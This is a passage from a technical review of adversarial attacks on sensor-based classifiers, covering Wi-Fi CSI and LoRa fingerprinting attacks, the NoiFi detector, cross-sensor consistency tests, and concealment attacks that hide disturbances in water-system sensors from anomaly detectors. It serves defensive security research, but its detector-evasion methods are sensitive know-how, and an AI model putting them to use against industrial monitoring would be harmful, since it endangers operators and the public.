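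The features can be raw signal samples. Each sample is a pair of numbers, I and Q, that together give the wave's amplitude and phase at one instant. The classifier in *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) reads 256 samples at a time. Ma and colleagues instead use a spectrogram, which records the signal's strength at each frequency over time. Their version is designed to reduce the influence of the surroundings.

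The receiver's own errors also affect the samples. If a transmitter runs 300 Hz too high and the receiver 100 Hz too high, the receiver measures an offset of 200 Hz. Replacing the receiver therefore changes every device's fingerprint, so a defender should repeat the tests afterwards.

### What the radio channel does to an attack

A wireless attacker cannot set the classifier's inputs directly. Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019) point out in *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning* that the attacker can only choose what to transmit and hope that it changes the received signal as intended. The attacker also observes a different signal from the victim's, because it arrives through a different channel.

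Suppose the attacker transmits aₖ on subcarrier k while a genuine pilot arrives. The attacker's signal passes through its own channel, gₖ, and the receiver's estimate becomes

ĥₖ = hₖ + gₖaₖ/sₖ + nₖ/sₖ

The attacker chooses aₖ, but the change to the feature also depends on gₖ, which depends on every reflection between the attacker and the receiver. The attacker may be able to estimate gₖ from the receiver's transmissions, but the estimate goes out of date when someone moves.

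A small error in gₖ can reverse the effect. Say the true amplitude is 1 and the attacker adds a wave of amplitude 0.2 to raise it to 1.2. If the added wave arrives in step with the genuine one, the result is 1.2. If it arrives a quarter of a cycle late, the result is √(1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02. If it arrives half a cycle late, which at 5 GHz takes only 3 cm of extra travel, the result is 0.8.

Timing errors affect each subcarrier differently. In common Wi-Fi formats the subcarriers are 312.5 kHz apart, so an error of 100 nanoseconds shifts the phase of the attacker's wave by a further 11.25° at each subcarrier. After 16 subcarriers, the shift reaches 180°, so a change meant to raise the amplitude lowers it. If the attacker's oscillator is slightly off frequency, energy meant for one subcarrier leaks into its neighbours.

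The attacker also has to detect a packet before interfering with it. A packet in LoRa, a long-range radio standard for low-power devices, opens with eight identical chirps. In Ma and colleagues' timing test, the attacker needs two chirps to synchronise and then up to a millisecond to start transmitting. At their settings a chirp lasts about 1.02 milliseconds, so between 25% and 37% of the opening gets through unaltered.

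An attacker who controls the Wi-Fi transmitter is an important exception. They can send altered pilots s′ₖ, so that the receiver computes hₖs′ₖ/sₖ (ignoring noise). This lets them scale each subcarrier by a chosen factor without knowing gₖ. *Noise, Why Can’t You Bend?* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 attack of this type by Changming Li and colleagues that caused misclassification without disrupting normal communication. Changing one pilot still affects that subcarrier at every receiving antenna.

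Malware on the receiver faces none of these obstacles. It can wait for the whole window, compute a change and write it directly into any of the 22,500 features. Shahriar and colleagues list malicious firmware and unauthorised access to stored CSI among the possible routes of attack. The threat record has one row for the receiver, with full read and write access, and another for a nearby transmitter, with imprecise write access to many features.

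To simulate the nearby transmitter, a tester should add the attack before the receiver's processing, as with a captured sensor:

x′ = φ(h∘s + g∘a + n)

Here φ includes the channel estimate and all later preprocessing. The tester searches for a transmission a that works on average over many random values of g and many starting times. A transmission that works for only one exact g is of little use to a real attacker.

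### An evaluation of CSI classifiers

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested six neural networks on UT-HAR and two other public datasets recorded indoors: NTU-HAR, which covers six activities, and NTU-HID, which covers the gaits of 14 people. Three of the networks were small, with 29,000 to 82,000 parameters, and three were large, with 227,000 to 11 million. Without an attack, the small networks were nearly as accurate as the large ones.

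The attacker has compromised the computer that runs the classifier and changes its inputs directly. The budget limits the change's energy relative to the input's. A limit of 10 dB allows a change with up to a tenth of the input's energy, 20 dB a hundredth and 40 dB a ten-thousandth. The researchers standardised each subcarrier, so if they measured the energy after that step, these fractions are not ratios of radio power.

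The attacks included PGD, DeepFool and a version of PGD with physical constraints. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and takes the shortest step across the nearest class boundary. After each step, the constrained version of PGD blends the change across neighbouring subcarriers, smooths it over time and gives it the correlation between antennas found in clean data. It also penalises altered windows that differ statistically from clean ones.

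The table gives white-box success rates in percent, each averaged over the other settings.

| Setting | UT-HAR | NTU-HAR | NTU-HID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 10 dB | 62.3 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| Budget of 20 dB | 55.8 | 44.6 | 34.4 |
| Budget of 40 dB | 5.7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| DeepFool | 65.1 | 58.8 | 52.3 |
| PGD | 57.4 | 47.6 | 33.8 |
| PGD with physical constraints | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Small models | 42.9 | 41.7 | 30.4 |
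| Large models | 35.9 | 26.9 | 25.6 |

The averages for each budget understate the danger from malware, because they appear to include the constrained attack, which almost always fails. If the constrained attack makes up a third of the results, the other attacks succeeded about 90% of the time on UT-HAR at 10 dB.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's results for universal perturbations cast doubt on their conclusion that physical constraints almost entirely neutralise the attacks. A universal perturbation is a single change, computed in advance, that the attacker adds to every input. At 10 dB, it succeeded 48.3% of the time without constraints and 22.4% with the correlation constraints. Constrained PGD, which tailors a change to each window, succeeded at most 5% of the time, also at 10 dB. A tailored attack should do at least as well as a universal one, since it can always use the universal change.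 The extra statistical penalty may explain the gap, or the repeated smoothing may have disrupted the search. In either case, the near-zero success rates for constrained PGD are weak evidence that physical constraints prevent these attacks.

The universal success rate fell to 0.8% when the researchers also averaged the updates over batches of windows. This averaging is a choice about how to search that an attacker need not make, although the researchers count it as added realism.

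The correlation constraints describe how a natural channel behaves. A well-synchronised transmitter can send very different values on neighbouring subcarriers, and malware can write them, so the constraints protect a system only if it checks for and rejects unnatural CSI. The researchers also sent nothing over the air, so the pilot attack by Li and colleagues, which used real transmissions, is a better guide to whether such attacks are possible.

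The difference between small and large models was clearest when the attacker had to build the attack on a substitute. These are the success rates at 10 dB, in percent:

| Substitute and target | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attacking another small model | 83.2 | 67.9 |
| Large, attacking another large model | 16.2 | 5.7 |
| Small, attacking a large model | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| Large, attacking a small model | 16.0 | 10.6 |

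Size may not be the cause, because the small models all used the same encoder design (a network that compresses the CSI before classification), while the large ones had three different architectures. The result gives manufacturers a reason not to reuse one encoder across products, since an attacker could buy one product, practise on it and then attack the others.

Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, helped the large models most. PGD attacks at 20 dB then succeeded against them 7.6% to 12.3% of the time, depending on the dataset, and their F1 score on clean data, which combines precision and recall, stayed above 97%. Attacks on the small models still succeeded 17.7% to 26.1% of the time, and on UT-HAR their clean F1 score fell from an average of 93.8% to 75.4%. A variant called TRADES, which also trains the model to give similar outputs on clean and altered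 inputs, kept that score at 85.9%, but attacks succeeded 32.8% of the time. Training and testing used the same type and size of attack, so these figures do not cover malware that makes larger changes.

### Attacks on radio fingerprinting

Ma and colleagues recorded 20 LoRa devices in an office over five months, with the transmitters two metres from the receiver and in its line of sight. They trained three types of neural network to tell ten of the devices apart, using 36,000 packets from each device. All three networks exceeded 92% accuracy on recordings from other days.

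An attacker with full knowledge of the convolutional network cut its accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2% using a PGD change with a thousandth of the signal's power. Random noise of the same power had almost no effect. The paper also reports 96.2% success with a change 250 times weaker than the first, which is hard to reconcile with the first change's slightly lower success.

Impersonating one chosen device took more power. When the attack had a thousandth of the signal's power, the network attributed 21.3% of packets to the target device, and at about a third, it attributed 98.9%. Based on the paper's formula, these rates seem to include packets that really came from the target, which would be about a tenth of the total. If so, the weaker attack succeeded on only about 13% of packets from the other nine devices.

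PGD can compute a perturbation only after processing the packet, and by then the packet has already been sent. For more practical tests, Ma and colleagues used universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every packet. The attack's success rate levelled off at 90% because a strong universal perturbation makes every packet look as if it came from the same device, and that label is correct for one device in ten.

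Their hardest test combined several obstacles. The attacker built the perturbation on a different type of network trained on different devices, and missed the start of each packet while synchronising. With 1.6% of the signal's power, the attack still caused errors on 81.7% of packets, compared with about 0.4% for random noise. (The paper's conclusion gives 80.5%.)

Even in this test, the researchers added the perturbation to the finished spectrogram, as malware would, rather than transmitting it by radio. A radio attacker's wave would combine with the original wave before the spectrogram is computed, and the spectrogram of the combined wave is not the sum of the two separate spectrograms. For example, two equal waves of power 1 combine to a power of 4 if they arrive in step and 0 if they arrive half a cycle apart. The 81.7% is therefore weak evidence of how often a transmitted perturbation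 would work.

Simpler attacks may be a more immediate concern. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* used six software-controlled radios: four legitimate transmitters, an access point and an attacker. The attacker transmitted the same frame that the legitimate devices had sent during training, and the neural network attributed 98.06% of the attacker's signals to device 4.

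That network could only label a signal as coming from one of the four legitimate devices, so it could not reject an unknown device. A fairer test let it reject any signal for which its confidence was below 95%. It rejected 21.19% of the attacker's signals in one condition and 5.13% in another, but the paper's text and table assign these figures to opposite conditions. In both conditions, more than three-quarters of the attacker's signals passed.

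The paper's explanation is that the network had learned the access point's surroundings and the frame's pattern along with the hardware differences. This fits another result, in which the network labelled device 4 as device 3 in 98.71% of cases without any attack, two hours after training and with the transmitters moved. A tester should try an unfamiliar transmitter and a change of location before trying gradient attacks.

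### Detecting manipulated CSI by shuffling its noise

Shahriar and colleagues developed NoiFi, a detector that runs alongside a CSI classifier. It relies on the fact that an adversarial change works only if its parts are in the right places. It processes each window as follows:

1. A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from clean CSI, reconstructs the window. Subtracting the reconstruction from the window leaves an estimate of the noise, η.
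2. NoiFi shuffles the entries of η to make five random versions, η⁽¹⁾ to η⁽⁵⁾. Each has the same values in a different order.
3. It passes η and the shuffled versions through the classifier up to its second-last layer, F, which turns each into a list of 512 numbers.
4. It computes the average distance between the original list and the shuffled ones:

α = (1/5) Σᵢ ‖F(η) − F(η⁽ⁱ⁾)‖₂

NoiFi raises an alarm if α exceeds a threshold set on clean data. Shuffling ordinary noise produces more ordinary noise, so α stays small, but shuffling an adversarial change destroys its effect on the classifier and makes α large.

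In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, an attack that changes each of n features by ε shifts the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. After shuffling, the signs of the changes no longer match the signs of the weights, so most of the effect cancels and the typical shift is about εm√n. The version of UT-HAR used with NoiFi has 45,000 features per window, so shuffling would make the shift about 200 times smaller.

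Shahriar and colleagues tested NoiFi on UT-HAR and on RoboFiSense, which contains CSI recorded near a moving robot arm. The table gives the percentage of attacks detected with a false-alarm rate below 1%. BIM, which Kurakin and colleagues described, applies the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) repeatedly.

| Dataset and attacker's knowledge | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT-HAR, white-box | 45 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
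| UT-HAR, black-box | 45 | 90 | 84 | 100 |
| RoboFiSense, white-box | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| RoboFiSense, black-box | 100 | 100 | 97 | 93 |

The researchers attribute NoiFi's weak result against FGSM on UT-HAR to the weakness of the attack, but in the white-box case FGSM changed the label in 72% of attempts. NoiFi detected 45% of attempts, so at least 27% changed the label and escaped detection. NoiSec, an earlier detector from the same group, did as well as NoiFi or better against all four black-box attacks on UT-HAR.

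The false-alarm rate is less certain than it appears in the table, because the harmless examples were easy for NoiFi. Each test used 100 attacks, and the harmless examples were the same perturbations with their entries shuffled, which NoiFi treats as normal by design. It also did well on random noise, isolated spikes and short bursts, but these were artificial too. New furniture or an unfamiliar activity might cause false alarms by leaving structured errors in the autoencoder's reconstruction, since shuffling would disrupt that structure as it does an attack's. A defender should measure false alarms on ordinary recordings from the building where the system will run.

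Each check takes about 10 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a graphics card. Running the shuffled versions through the classifier takes most of that time, so the delay could be much longer on a Wi-Fi access point.

Shahriar and colleagues tested an informed attacker by modifying PGD to raise the classifier's loss while lowering α to avoid detection, averaging over random shuffles. On UT-HAR, the attack changed the label less often as it gave more weight to avoiding detection, and NoiFi still separated the successful attacks from harmless inputs almost perfectly.

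This is encouraging, but the test omitted two kinds of attack. The tested attack computed α from the perturbation itself, whereas NoiFi computes it from what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A stronger attacker would look for a change that the autoencoder reproduces, because subtracting the reconstruction would then remove most of the evidence. The researchers also excluded gradient-free attacks as too slow for live CSI, but speed matters less for a universal perturbation, which the attacker can prepare in advance.

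Like other checks on a single sensor, NoiFi would miss a replay of genuine CSI, such as a recording of someone walking. A second receiver in the same room might show that nobody is there.

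## Checking each sensor against the others

A replayed recording passes any check that uses only the sensor it came from, because the readings are genuine. Tharayil and colleagues encountered this limit with their software defence for phones. One version learns what normal gyroscope or magnetometer readings look like and raises an alarm when readings are unusual, so it can detect crude interference but not a replay.

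Their other version compares the two sensors. When a phone turns, the gyroscope measures the rate of turn, and the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, as measured by the magnetometer, shifts by a matching angle. Each sensor's readings can therefore predict the other's. Replaying yesterday's gyroscope recording would work only if the owner happened to turn the phone in the same way at the same moments today. The comparison has to tolerate noise from both sensors, and it fails against an attacker who controls both.

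Few pairs of sensors have such an exact relation. No formula gives a person's ankle acceleration from their heart signal, for example, although both change when the person starts to run. The defender has to learn relations like this one from data.

### The conditional test

Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021), in *Feature Shift Detection*, turn this idea into a statistical test. Let p be the distribution of readings in a trusted reference period and q their distribution in a recent period. A marginal test checks whether the distribution of one feature, xⱼ, has changed when taken alone. A conditional test checks whether the distribution of xⱼ given all the other features, x₋ⱼ, has changed. If nothing is wrong, then

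q(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) = p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) for every x₋ⱼ

An attacker who loops old readings from sensor j preserves that sensor's marginal distribution, but the joint distribution becomes p(xⱼ)·p(x₋ⱼ), as if the sensor were attached to a different person. To preserve the joint distribution too, the attacker would need to know the other sensors' current readings.

The size of the change is the average distance φ between the two conditional distributions:

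γⱼ = E[φ(p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ), q(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ))]

Kulinski and colleagues estimate γⱼ in two main ways. The nearest-neighbour version makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions. For given values x₋ⱼ of the other features, it finds the k reference samples with the closest values and collects their readings of xⱼ. It does the same with the recent samples, then measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). With many sensors, even the nearest samples may be too far away to give a good estimate of the conditional distribution.

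The density-model version fits a formula for the joint density to each set of samples, such as a multivariate normal distribution. It can then use the gradient of the log density, which statisticians call the score function. The joint density splits into two factors:

log p(x) = log p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) + log p(x₋ⱼ)

The last term does not contain xⱼ, so it disappears when we differentiate with respect to xⱼ. Component j of the joint gradient is therefore also the gradient of the conditional log density for sensor j. The statistic becomes

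γⱼ = E[(∂log p(x)/∂xⱼ − ∂log q(x)/∂xⱼ)²]

Computing one gradient of each fitted density gives the term for every sensor at once, even if the density model is a deep neural network. The other versions need a separate calculation for each sensor.

To judge whether γⱼ is unusually large, Kulinski and colleagues pool the two sets of samples, draw new pairs of sets from the pool at random and recompute the statistic. (A later section covers the choice of alarm threshold.)

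### An example with two sensors and then three

Suppose two sensors have standardised, normally distributed readings with a correlation of 0.95. The suspect sensor reads −0.5 and its neighbour reads 1.5. On its own, −0.5 is ordinary, since more than 60% of genuine readings lie further from the average.

Given the neighbour's reading, the suspect sensor's expected value is 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.425, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31. The reported value is off by 1.925, or about 6.2 standard deviations.

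The reverse test gives nearly the same result. If the suspect's −0.5 is correct, the neighbour should read −0.475, but it reads 1.5, which is about 6.3 standard deviations off. The gradient of the log density at this point is (19.7, −20.3), and multiplying each component by 0.31 gives the same two deviations, apart from sign and rounding.

Comparing two sensors can reveal tampering, but identifying which one is false requires a third. Replaying either sensor's readings produces the same joint distribution, p(x₁)·p(x₂), so no test on that distribution can tell the two attacks apart, no matter how many readings it uses.

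Suppose a third sensor, also correlated at 0.95 with each of the others, reads 1.4. Predicting each sensor from the other two leaves an error with a standard deviation of about 0.27.

| Sensor | Reading | Expected from the other two | Standard deviations off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | −0.5 | 1.41 | 7.0 |
| Neighbour | 1.5 | 0.44 | 3.9 |
| Third sensor | 1.4 | 0.49 | 3.3 |

All three sensors look wrong, because the false reading distorts the predictions for the two sensors that were not attacked. The suspect sensor is furthest off. If the defender leaves it out, the neighbour and the third sensor differ from their expected relation by only half a standard deviation. If the defender leaves out the neighbour instead, the suspect sensor is still 5.9 standard deviations from the value predicted from the third sensor.

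*Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to define the corrupted features as the smallest set whose removal makes the reference and recent distributions agree. With two sensors, removing either one is enough, so the definition gives no unique answer.

The same definition can wrongly identify an uncompromised sensor as the attacked one. If an attacker controls two of the three sensors and keeps them consistent with each other, the smallest set to remove is the uncompromised sensor. The third sensor therefore has to belong to a different risk group. For example, a test of one ankle channel should predict it from the chest and wrist instead of from the other eight ankle channels.

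### Results on simulated sensors

Kulinski and colleagues simulated 25 sensors linked in four patterns: every sensor to every other, a ring, a grid and a random network. They attacked a sensor by shuffling its readings in the recent samples, which keeps its marginal distribution the same but breaks its relation to the other sensors.

The tests varied in how much the other sensors reveal about the attacked one, measured by mutual information. For normal distributions, this is −½ ln(1 − R²), where R is the correlation between a sensor's readings and the best prediction of them from the other sensors. Assuming natural logarithms, the tested range of 0.2 to 0.01 corresponds to R between 0.57 and 0.14. The two-sensor example has a mutual information of 1.16, so these tests were much harder.

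The table gives results for attacks on one unknown sensor, averaged over the four patterns. A result counts as correct only if the method raised an alarm and named the right sensor. Each cell gives precision (the share of alarms that were correct), then recall (the share of attacks correctly identified).

| Mutual information | Density model, gradient | Density model, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Nearest neighbours | Marginal test |
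|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.87 | 0.65, 0.82 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.92, 0.86 | 0.92, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.87, 0.55 | 0.86, 0.46 | 0.56, 0.52 | 0.25, 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.61, 0.13 | 0.58, 0.10 | 0.48, 0.36 | 0.25, 0.00 |
| Seconds per test | 0.044 | 1.408 | 2.246 | 0.200 |

The gradient version was about 30 times faster than the other density-model version and usually more accurate. The marginal test detected almost nothing, as expected, since the attack was designed to leave the marginal distribution unchanged.

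When several sensors are compromised, an attack is easier to detect but its sources are harder to name. These are the results of the gradient version on the grid with a mutual information of 0.05:

| Compromised sensors | Attacks detected | Precision in naming sensors | Recall in naming sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.56 | 0.64 |

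Each additional compromised sensor breaks more of the relations between sensors, which makes the attack easier to detect, but it also leaves fewer uncompromised sensors for comparison. The attacker in these tests kept the compromised sensors consistent with one another. Kulinski and colleagues set the number of sensors the method should flag, which a real defender would not know.

They also ran the test on a sliding window of simulated readings with three compromised sensors. When every sensor was linked to every other, a window of 200 readings detected 63% of attacks and identified 21% of the compromised sensors, while a window of 600 detected every attack and identified 70% of the sensors. However, detection precision fell from 0.87 to 0.69 with the longer window. They suggest starting with 500 readings, which is ten seconds of MHealth data. Successive readings in that dataset resemble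 each other, though, so they contain less information than 500 independent ones.

Later methods aim to identify the corrupted sensors more accurately. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) evaluates *DataFix*, which trains a random forest to tell reference samples from recent ones, removes the features that help most, and repeats until the two sets look alike. It scored lower on three simulated datasets where the correlations between features changed, as they do in a replay. Barrabés and colleagues replace this loop with a neural network that takes summaries of both datasets and outputs each feature's probability of corruption. They report better accuracy and speed than earlier methods. They assume that some features remain uncorrupted, because otherwise there would be nothing to compare against.

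### Natural changes in the relations

The results on real-world data are much less encouraging. Kulinski and colleagues used data on household energy use, readings from gas sensors in a home and daily COVID-19 deaths in ten US jurisdictions. They first shuffled the samples, which removed natural change over time but kept the relations between features. They then repeated the test in the original order, setting the alarm threshold from stretches of clean data to allow for natural change.

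| Dataset | Shuffled: attacks detected | Shuffled: right feature named | Original order: attacks detected | Original order: right feature named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household energy | 96.2% | 96.2% | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Gas sensors | 100% | 75.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| COVID-19 deaths | 82.8% | 44.8% | 0% | 0% |

With the original threshold method, the test raised an alarm in every trial, whether or not there was an attack. The adjusted threshold was so high that the attacks disappeared among ordinary changes. A deep density model raised detection on the energy data to 62.6%, but only 55% of its alarms were correct when half of the trials contained an attack, which is barely better than chance. It named the right feature in 3.8% of attacks. (The COVID-19 result deserves little weight, because the researchers created about 10,000 samples by interpolating between daily figures.)

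The same problem would affect the activity recogniser. A walking person's wrist stops swinging in time with the ankle when they carry a shopping bag or push a pram. The reference data must include these situations, or the test will treat them as tampering.

Industrial detectors show a similar gap between simulation and practice, so a detector's simulated score is a poor guide to how well it will work in a plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors, some of which model dependencies between measurements, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On a simulated chemical process, at the second of four severity levels, the classical detectors caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances. On data from a real sodium cooling facility, detection rates fell by varying amounts, and the neural detectors did worst.

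The way researchers split the data can also inflate results. *AquaSense-ICS* (Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati, 2026) combined real sensor readings with a simulated water network and added attacks, including replays. A random forest scored almost perfectly when the researchers split the rows at random and computed the labels from the model's input features. The best detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.64 on attack types missing from the training data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers cannot use this dataset to test whether real and simulated channels can check each other, because the real sensor never measured the simulated network.

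### Weak relations, small changes and informed attackers

A conditional test also fails if the sensors are independent. In that case p(xⱼ)·p(x₋ⱼ) is the true distribution, so the test cannot detect a replay. Before relying on the test, a defender can measure how well the other risk groups predict each sensor's readings. A sensor whose readings they cannot predict needs another form of protection, such as a spare from a different supplier in the same place.

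Small changes can go undetected even when the sensors are strongly related. In the two-sensor example, suppose malware on the suspect device adds 0.1 to each true reading. That is only about a third of the conditional standard deviation, too little to detect from a single pair of readings. A constant shift can be detected by averaging enough pairs (over 100 independent pairs, it would be about 3.2 standard errors), but the attacker may need to alter only a few readings to change a label.

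This case also exposes a gap in the attack model of Kulinski and colleagues. They argue that an attacker who cannot see the other sensors can do no better than imitate the marginal distribution. Malware on a device can do better, because it sees the device's true readings, which already follow those of the neighbouring sensors. Changing the true readings slightly preserves most of that relation, while replaying old readings loses it.

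An attacker who can see the neighbouring sensor's reading can also report 0.95 times that reading plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.31, which passes the conditional test. However, they cannot then report −0.5 while the neighbour reads 1.5. The test still limits the values they can send, so whether the attack succeeds depends on how much the classifier's decision can change within those limits.

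### Hiding from a reconstruction-based detector

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied attackers who disturb a water system and alter sensor readings to hide the disturbance. The detector is an autoencoder trained to reproduce normal readings from all the sensors together. For n sensors with readings xᵢ and reconstructions x̂ᵢ, its error is

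e = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The detector raises an alarm when the error, averaged over several time steps, exceeds a threshold set using normal data. In principle, this checks the sensors against one another, because a reading that contradicts the others should be hard to reproduce.

Averaging the error across sensors lets an attacker stop an alarm without correcting every abnormal reading. Suppose a system has ten sensors and an alarm threshold of 0.5, and a disturbance makes two readings differ from their reconstructions by 2 each, while the other eight match. The mean squared error is (4 + 4)/10 = 0.8, which raises an alarm. If the attacker changes one of the two readings to match its reconstruction, and the other reconstructions stay the same, the error falls to 0.4 and the alarm stops, although the second reading is still off by 2.

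Erba and colleagues compared three methods of hiding:

- A replay attack sends readings recorded at the same time on an earlier day.
- An iterative attack knows the detector. It finds the sensor with the largest error, tries values from that sensor's normal range and keeps the best one, then repeats.
- A learned attack does not know the detector. It trains its own autoencoder on normal readings and uses it to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

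They tested these on BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 variables, and WADI, a real water-distribution testbed from which they used 82 sensors. The table gives the detector's recall, which here means the share of moments under attack that it flagged. When the attacker hid nothing, recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI.

| Dataset | Sensors altered | Replay | Iterative attack | Learned attack |
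|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | 43 (all) | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL | 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| BATADAL | 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| BATADAL | 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| WADI | 82 (all) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI | 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| WADI | 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| WADI | 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Replaying old readings from every sensor hides the disturbance almost completely, because those readings are consistent with one another. Replaying 25 of BATADAL's 43 sensors makes the attack easier to detect than replaying none, because the replayed readings are inconsistent with the live ones. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay makes an attack easier to detect unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the features. In their own results, however, replaying four sensors on WADI lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.44, and replaying the sensors of a single controller on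 BATADAL lowered it from 0.60 to 0.36.

The other two methods worked with very few sensors. The table somewhat overstates their effectiveness, because the researchers chose the most useful sensors for each attack. But even when the attacker was limited to the sensors of one controller, the iterative attack cut recall on WADI to 0.12 and the learned attack cut it to 0.36.

Erba and colleagues also tested how much an attacker gains from seeing the other sensors. Using the learned method, an attacker who could alter one controller's sensors cut recall to 0.34 on BATADAL and 0.36 on WADI if they could read every sensor, and to 0.39 and 0.45 if they could read only the ones they could alter. The attack was weaker with less information but still effective. They say that being unable to read the other sensors makes no difference to the iterative attack, which is doubtful because that attack computes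 the detector's error from all the readings.

The learned attack also transferred to detectors with two other neural network designs. It took about 5 milliseconds per time step on WADI, fast enough for live use. In a trial on the physical testbed, the detector caught four of five disturbances when the attacker did not hide them, and none when the attacker hid them with either the iterative or the learned attack. The attacker could alter all the sensors, so the trial confirms the speed of the attacks but does not show what an attacker could do with access to only some sensors.

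Other research on water systems supports this. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) reports that Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks on another testbed, SWaT, by altering an average of 2.87 of its 12 monitored sensors. The paper's own attack on industrial networks changes only when observations arrive, not their values, so checking sensors against each other also requires trustworthy timestamps. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulates an attacker who learns a model of a fluoridation process and alters both its commands and its sensor signals. When the attacker's model was inaccurate or the sensors were noisy, a detector called PASAD caught these attacks more reliably than the traditional CUSUM method, which adds up small deviations over time.

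### Finding changes that a detector cannot see

*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to find such weaknesses before an attacker does. In the two-sensor example, suppose a detector monitors only the difference x₁ − 0.95x₂. An attacker who controls just the first sensor and shifts it by 1 produces a deviation of 1/0.31 ≈ 3.2. An attacker who controls both can raise x₂ by 1 and x₁ by 0.95, which leaves the difference unchanged. This undetected change moves the score of a classifier that uses the sum x₁ + x₂ by 1.95, but has no effect on one that uses only x₁ − 0.95x₂.

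Chebolu and colleagues measure this with a visibility margin:

Γ = min ‖Jb‖ over all b with u·b = 1

The vector b is the change to the sensors the attacker controls, J describes how the detector's measurements respond to that change, and u describes how the classifier's score responds. Γ is the least evidence the attacker must leave per unit of harm, with the evidence scaled by the normal noise. If Γ is zero, the detector has a blind spot, at least for small changes. The responses to larger changes may be nonlinear, so the researchers confirm each suspected weakness with an actual attack on the complete system.

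The researchers tested the method on a hydraulic rig with 17 channels, where models predict the condition of four components. The attacker could rescale and shift the readings of the compromised channels, and they recomputed all the features from the altered readings. One detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel, but it had a blind spot in 64.7% of the cases examined. Each case paired one of the four predictions with a set of one to four compromised channels. This detector tracked only eight combinations of the 85 features. A version that tracked all 85 had no complete blind spots.

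Attacks aimed at the prediction did more harm than attacks that only tried to stay hidden. They produced a falsely reassuring result, such as a healthy reading for a worn component, in 11.9% to 16.9% of cases, compared with 5.1% to 7.3% for the others. They also set off more alarms (a median of 49.2% against 36.5%), so they did more undetected harm than the others mostly when the changes were small.

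A defender can use the margin to decide which sets of sensors to examine first. In ten checks, the sets with the lowest margins contained a median of four confirmed weaknesses, compared with none for sets picked at random. Ranking the sets by how strongly they move the prediction also found four. A defender who has already measured each sensor's influence may therefore gain little from ranking sets by margin, but the margin also shows which changes the detector misses.

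That information can guide the choice of an extra sensor. In a second test, a linear detector monitored five sources of data used to predict crop yields. The detector had a harmful blind spot for six of the 31 possible sets of compromised sources. Adding a direct check on fertiliser use reduced the six to two, and adding another direct check on the area planted removed those two.

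## Re-running the classifier without a suspected sensor

A defender can test whether a label depends on a suspected sensor by removing that sensor's readings and running the classifier again. If forged ankle readings are the only reason the classifier reports "walking", then "walking" should disappear when the defender removes them. Repeating this for each risk group shows which devices the label depends on. Consistency checks instead look for readings that do not fit together, whether or not they affect the label.

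An ordinary classifier is badly suited to being re-run without a suspected sensor because it was trained only on complete inputs. If its output changes, the cause could be the removal of the attack or just the nine missing channels. In *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models*, Kurniawan, Ohsita and colleagues (2023) therefore built a feature-removable model, a classifier whose output is still usable when some of its inputs are missing.

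### A classifier that accepts missing sensors

The model is a version of their activity recogniser with a new first and last layer. The first layer sets the removed channels to zero and enlarges the contribution of the others:

hᵢ = a((N_all / N_kept) · Σₖ wₖᵢxₖ + bᵢ)

Here xₖ is an input, wₖᵢ is its weight, bᵢ is a constant and the function a is the activation function. Removing the ankle device leaves 14 of the 23 channels, so the layer multiplies the sum by 23/14 ≈ 1.64 to keep it near its usual size. Zero should be a neutral value, as it is for standardised channels. In raw units, zero on all three axes of an accelerometer would mean free fall.

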